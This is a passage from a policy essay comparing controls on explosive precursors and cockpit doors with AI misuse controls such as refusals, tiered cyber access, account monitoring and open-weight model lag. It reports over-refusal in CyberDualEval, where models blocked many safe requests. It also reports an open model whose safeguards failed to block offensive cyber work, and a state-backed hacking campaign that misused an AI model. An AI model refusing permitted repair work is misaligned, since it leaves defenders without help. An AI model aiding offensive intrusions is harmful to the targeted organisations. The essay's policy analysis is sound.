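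An earlier National Academies committee set a more modest aim in *Containing the Threat from Illegal Bombings* (1998). It judged that controlling materials could not prevent all bombings, but could make bombers' work harder and raise their chance of getting caught. The European rules look worthwhile by that standard, because the police receive reports they would not otherwise have. The evidence that the rules have reduced the number of bombings is weak.

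### Cockpit doors

After September 11, the Federal Aviation Administration required American airlines to fit reinforced cockpit doors by April 2003, and other countries followed. The doors barely inconvenience lawful passengers, who have no need to enter the cockpit. They also work against hijackers nobody has identified, which matters for repurposed technologies because attackers who use them are so hard to pick out beforehand.

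Nobody has flown a hijacked airliner into a building since September 11, 2001, but reinforced cockpit doors are not the only reason. Governments also improved passenger screening, and passengers who expect to die are much more likely to fight back, as those on the fourth hijacked aircraft did.

In a 2008 study, the engineer Mark Stewart and the political scientist John Mueller tried to separate the effects of hardened cockpit doors from those of air marshals, the armed officers who travel on some flights. They estimated that the doors cost about $800,000 per life saved and the marshals $180 million. Both estimates assume that all the added security saved about 300 lives a year, equivalent to preventing one September 11 every decade, and both depend on guesses about each measure's share. The comparison between the two measures is more reliable than either estimate. The doors cost roughly $40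 million a year and the marshals $900 million, so even if both saved the same number of lives, the doors would be more than twenty times as cost-effective.

The cockpit doors also created a new danger. Their designers had assumed that the threat would come from the cabin, but in March 2015 the co-pilot of a Germanwings airliner locked the captain out and crashed the aircraft in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

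Target protection suits aviation because even a country as large as the United States has only several thousand airliners, and the government can instruct their owners. Barriers can also protect a seafront or a Christmas market from lorries, but no country can put them along every busy street.

### The same controls for AI

All four kinds of control have counterparts in AI.

| Control | Ordinary goods | AI systems |
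|---|---|---|
| Restrict the most dangerous inputs | The public cannot buy the strongest precursors | The model refuses the most dangerous requests |
| Check users | Licences and questions about a buyer's trade | Only approved users get advanced cyber abilities |
| Watch for suspicious use | Shops report odd purchases | The company monitors accounts |
| Protect targets | Cockpit doors and street barriers | Software repairs, bank checks, screening of DNA orders |

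A refusal resembles the rule that lets households buy a weaker product, because the company blocks a narrow set of answers and leaves the rest of the model available. In practice, the blocked set is sometimes broad. In the CyberDualEval tests, the models that refused every risky request also refused many safe ones, which hinders people who repair software. Safeguards also differ greatly in strength. When the British and American governments' AI institutes tested the open model Kimi K3, its safeguards did not block offensive cyber work, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

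Tiered access works more like a licence. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the public version refused advanced cyber requests, and the company limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. It planned to widen access through a programme called Daybreak, with less restrictive safeguards for those admitted. This suits cyber work better than a blanket refusal, because defenders need the same ability to find flaws as attackers do. Deciding whom to admit is difficult, however. A large bank can easily prove who it is and why it needs the model, while a volunteer who maintains widely used free software may have only a website and a record of past work. If the company admits only the bank, it excludes someone whose repairs would protect thousands of organisations.

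Account monitoring has an advantage over the precursor rules because an AI company can see everything a customer asks its model over weeks, while a shop sees only one purchase. The American committee had no good solution for buyers who spread purchases among several shops. Anthropic said it detected the Chinese state-sponsored hacking campaign in September 2025 by noticing suspicious activity, then banned the accounts and warned the victims. The group still broke into a few of its targets, so monitoring limited the damage but didn't prevent all of it. AI companies could also copy the European system of national contact points, which would let investigators connect reports from different companies but would reduce users' privacy somewhat.

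Customers and governments mostly have to trust what a company says about its controls. British officials check shops' compliance fairly easily by posing as customers, but an AI company's safeguards are harder to inspect from outside. Brundage and colleagues therefore want independent auditors to see confidential information and verify that promised safeguards exist.

### Limits on the model or defences downstream

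Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that efforts against AI misuse should go mostly into protecting its targets. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they point out that a model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish marketing from fraud. The words may be identical, and the harm depends on who sends them and what they link to. To prevent every misuse, a developer would have to make the model refuse many innocent requests. Spam filters and web browsers have more of the relevant information, and they also stop frauds that people write themselves.

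Critics of limiting powerful AI models to a few developers also argue that the policy depends on every developer keeping to it. If one publishes a comparable model, the protection largely disappears, and a society that relied on it will have neglected its other defences. The policy also concentrates power in a few companies.

The argument about context is convincing for emails but weaker for AI agents that carry out whole attacks. When an agent breaks into a network, the company running the agent can see which network it is in and what it is taking, which is much of the information that Narayanan and Kapoor say is missing. The company may still be unable to tell an attacker from a hired security tester, but it can ask for proof, as a seller of precursors must.

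The best reason to restrict the model is that some targets are very hard to protect. Cockpit doors took about a year and a half to fit. Hospitals, water companies and small firms run vast amounts of old software, often with nobody assigned to repair it, whereas an AI company can restrict a model in a day. Biological weapons threaten everyone, and the downstream defences of vaccines, clean air and DNA screening take years to build up. The experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected model safeguards and compulsory DNA screening together to remove most of the added risk of an epidemic, but their forecast does not show which measure would reduce the risk more.

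Narayanan and Kapoor seem right about fraud, where losses are recoverable and banks already have defences. They seem wrong about biology if their argument means leaving models unrestricted while governments build defences that do not yet exist. Bengio and colleagues describe a related dilemma in which governments may entrench ineffective measures by acting early or leave people exposed by waiting for conclusive evidence. A company can loosen an unnecessary refusal later, but nobody can recall a model after thousands of people have downloaded it, so it makes sense to be more cautious about publishing a model's weights than about most other decisions.

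Cyber attacks fall between these cases. Defenders can repair software, but they need time, and limits on access may give it to them.

### How long access limits can last

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, compared two leading open models with closed models released earlier and estimated that the open models lagged by 4 to 7 months. AISI had previously measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

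AISI tested open models on 70 short tasks and on a simulated company network. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months before, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one from five months before. On the network, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse there than a seven-month-old closed model that had not been among the best at release, so on long attacks it was probably more than seven months behind the best closed models. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it had few such networks. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, since it made no special effort to get their best performance.

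The open models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, a long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with the closed models and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with a closed model, though this helps only if DeepSeek can sometimes succeed.

If the same lag applied to Astra, an open model with similar cyber abilities would appear between January and April 2027. But AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that closed models made in April 2026. The British and American test of Kimi K3 suggests that open models had not done so by the time of the test. Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 and set a new standard for open models, but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. The lag can widen suddenly when closed models make such a jump, and shrink just as fast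 if an open developer finds out what produced it.

The value of the delay depends on how quickly defenders fix dangerous flaws in the meantime. If they fixed 10% of the remaining flaws each month, they would have fixed 34% after four months, 52% after seven and 65% after ten. At that rate, returning from the current lag to the older one would help considerably, but even ten months would leave about a third of the flaws open. If defenders did nothing, a longer lag would only postpone the attacks.

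This is a reason to give defenders early access to the most capable models, as OpenAI's tiers are meant to do, and to use the delay to help the organisations least able to protect themselves. It is a much weaker reason to keep a model closed indefinitely. Open models let hospitals process records without sending them to an outside company, and let researchers study how the models work. People lose these benefits for as long as a restriction lasts.

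AISI's estimate covers only cyber abilities. For AI in general, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a similar lag of four to eight months, based on other organisations' data. A few months is long enough to repair much software, but far too short to stockpile vaccines or pass DNA screening laws. Restrictions on AI help with biology would therefore have to last much longer to be equally useful.
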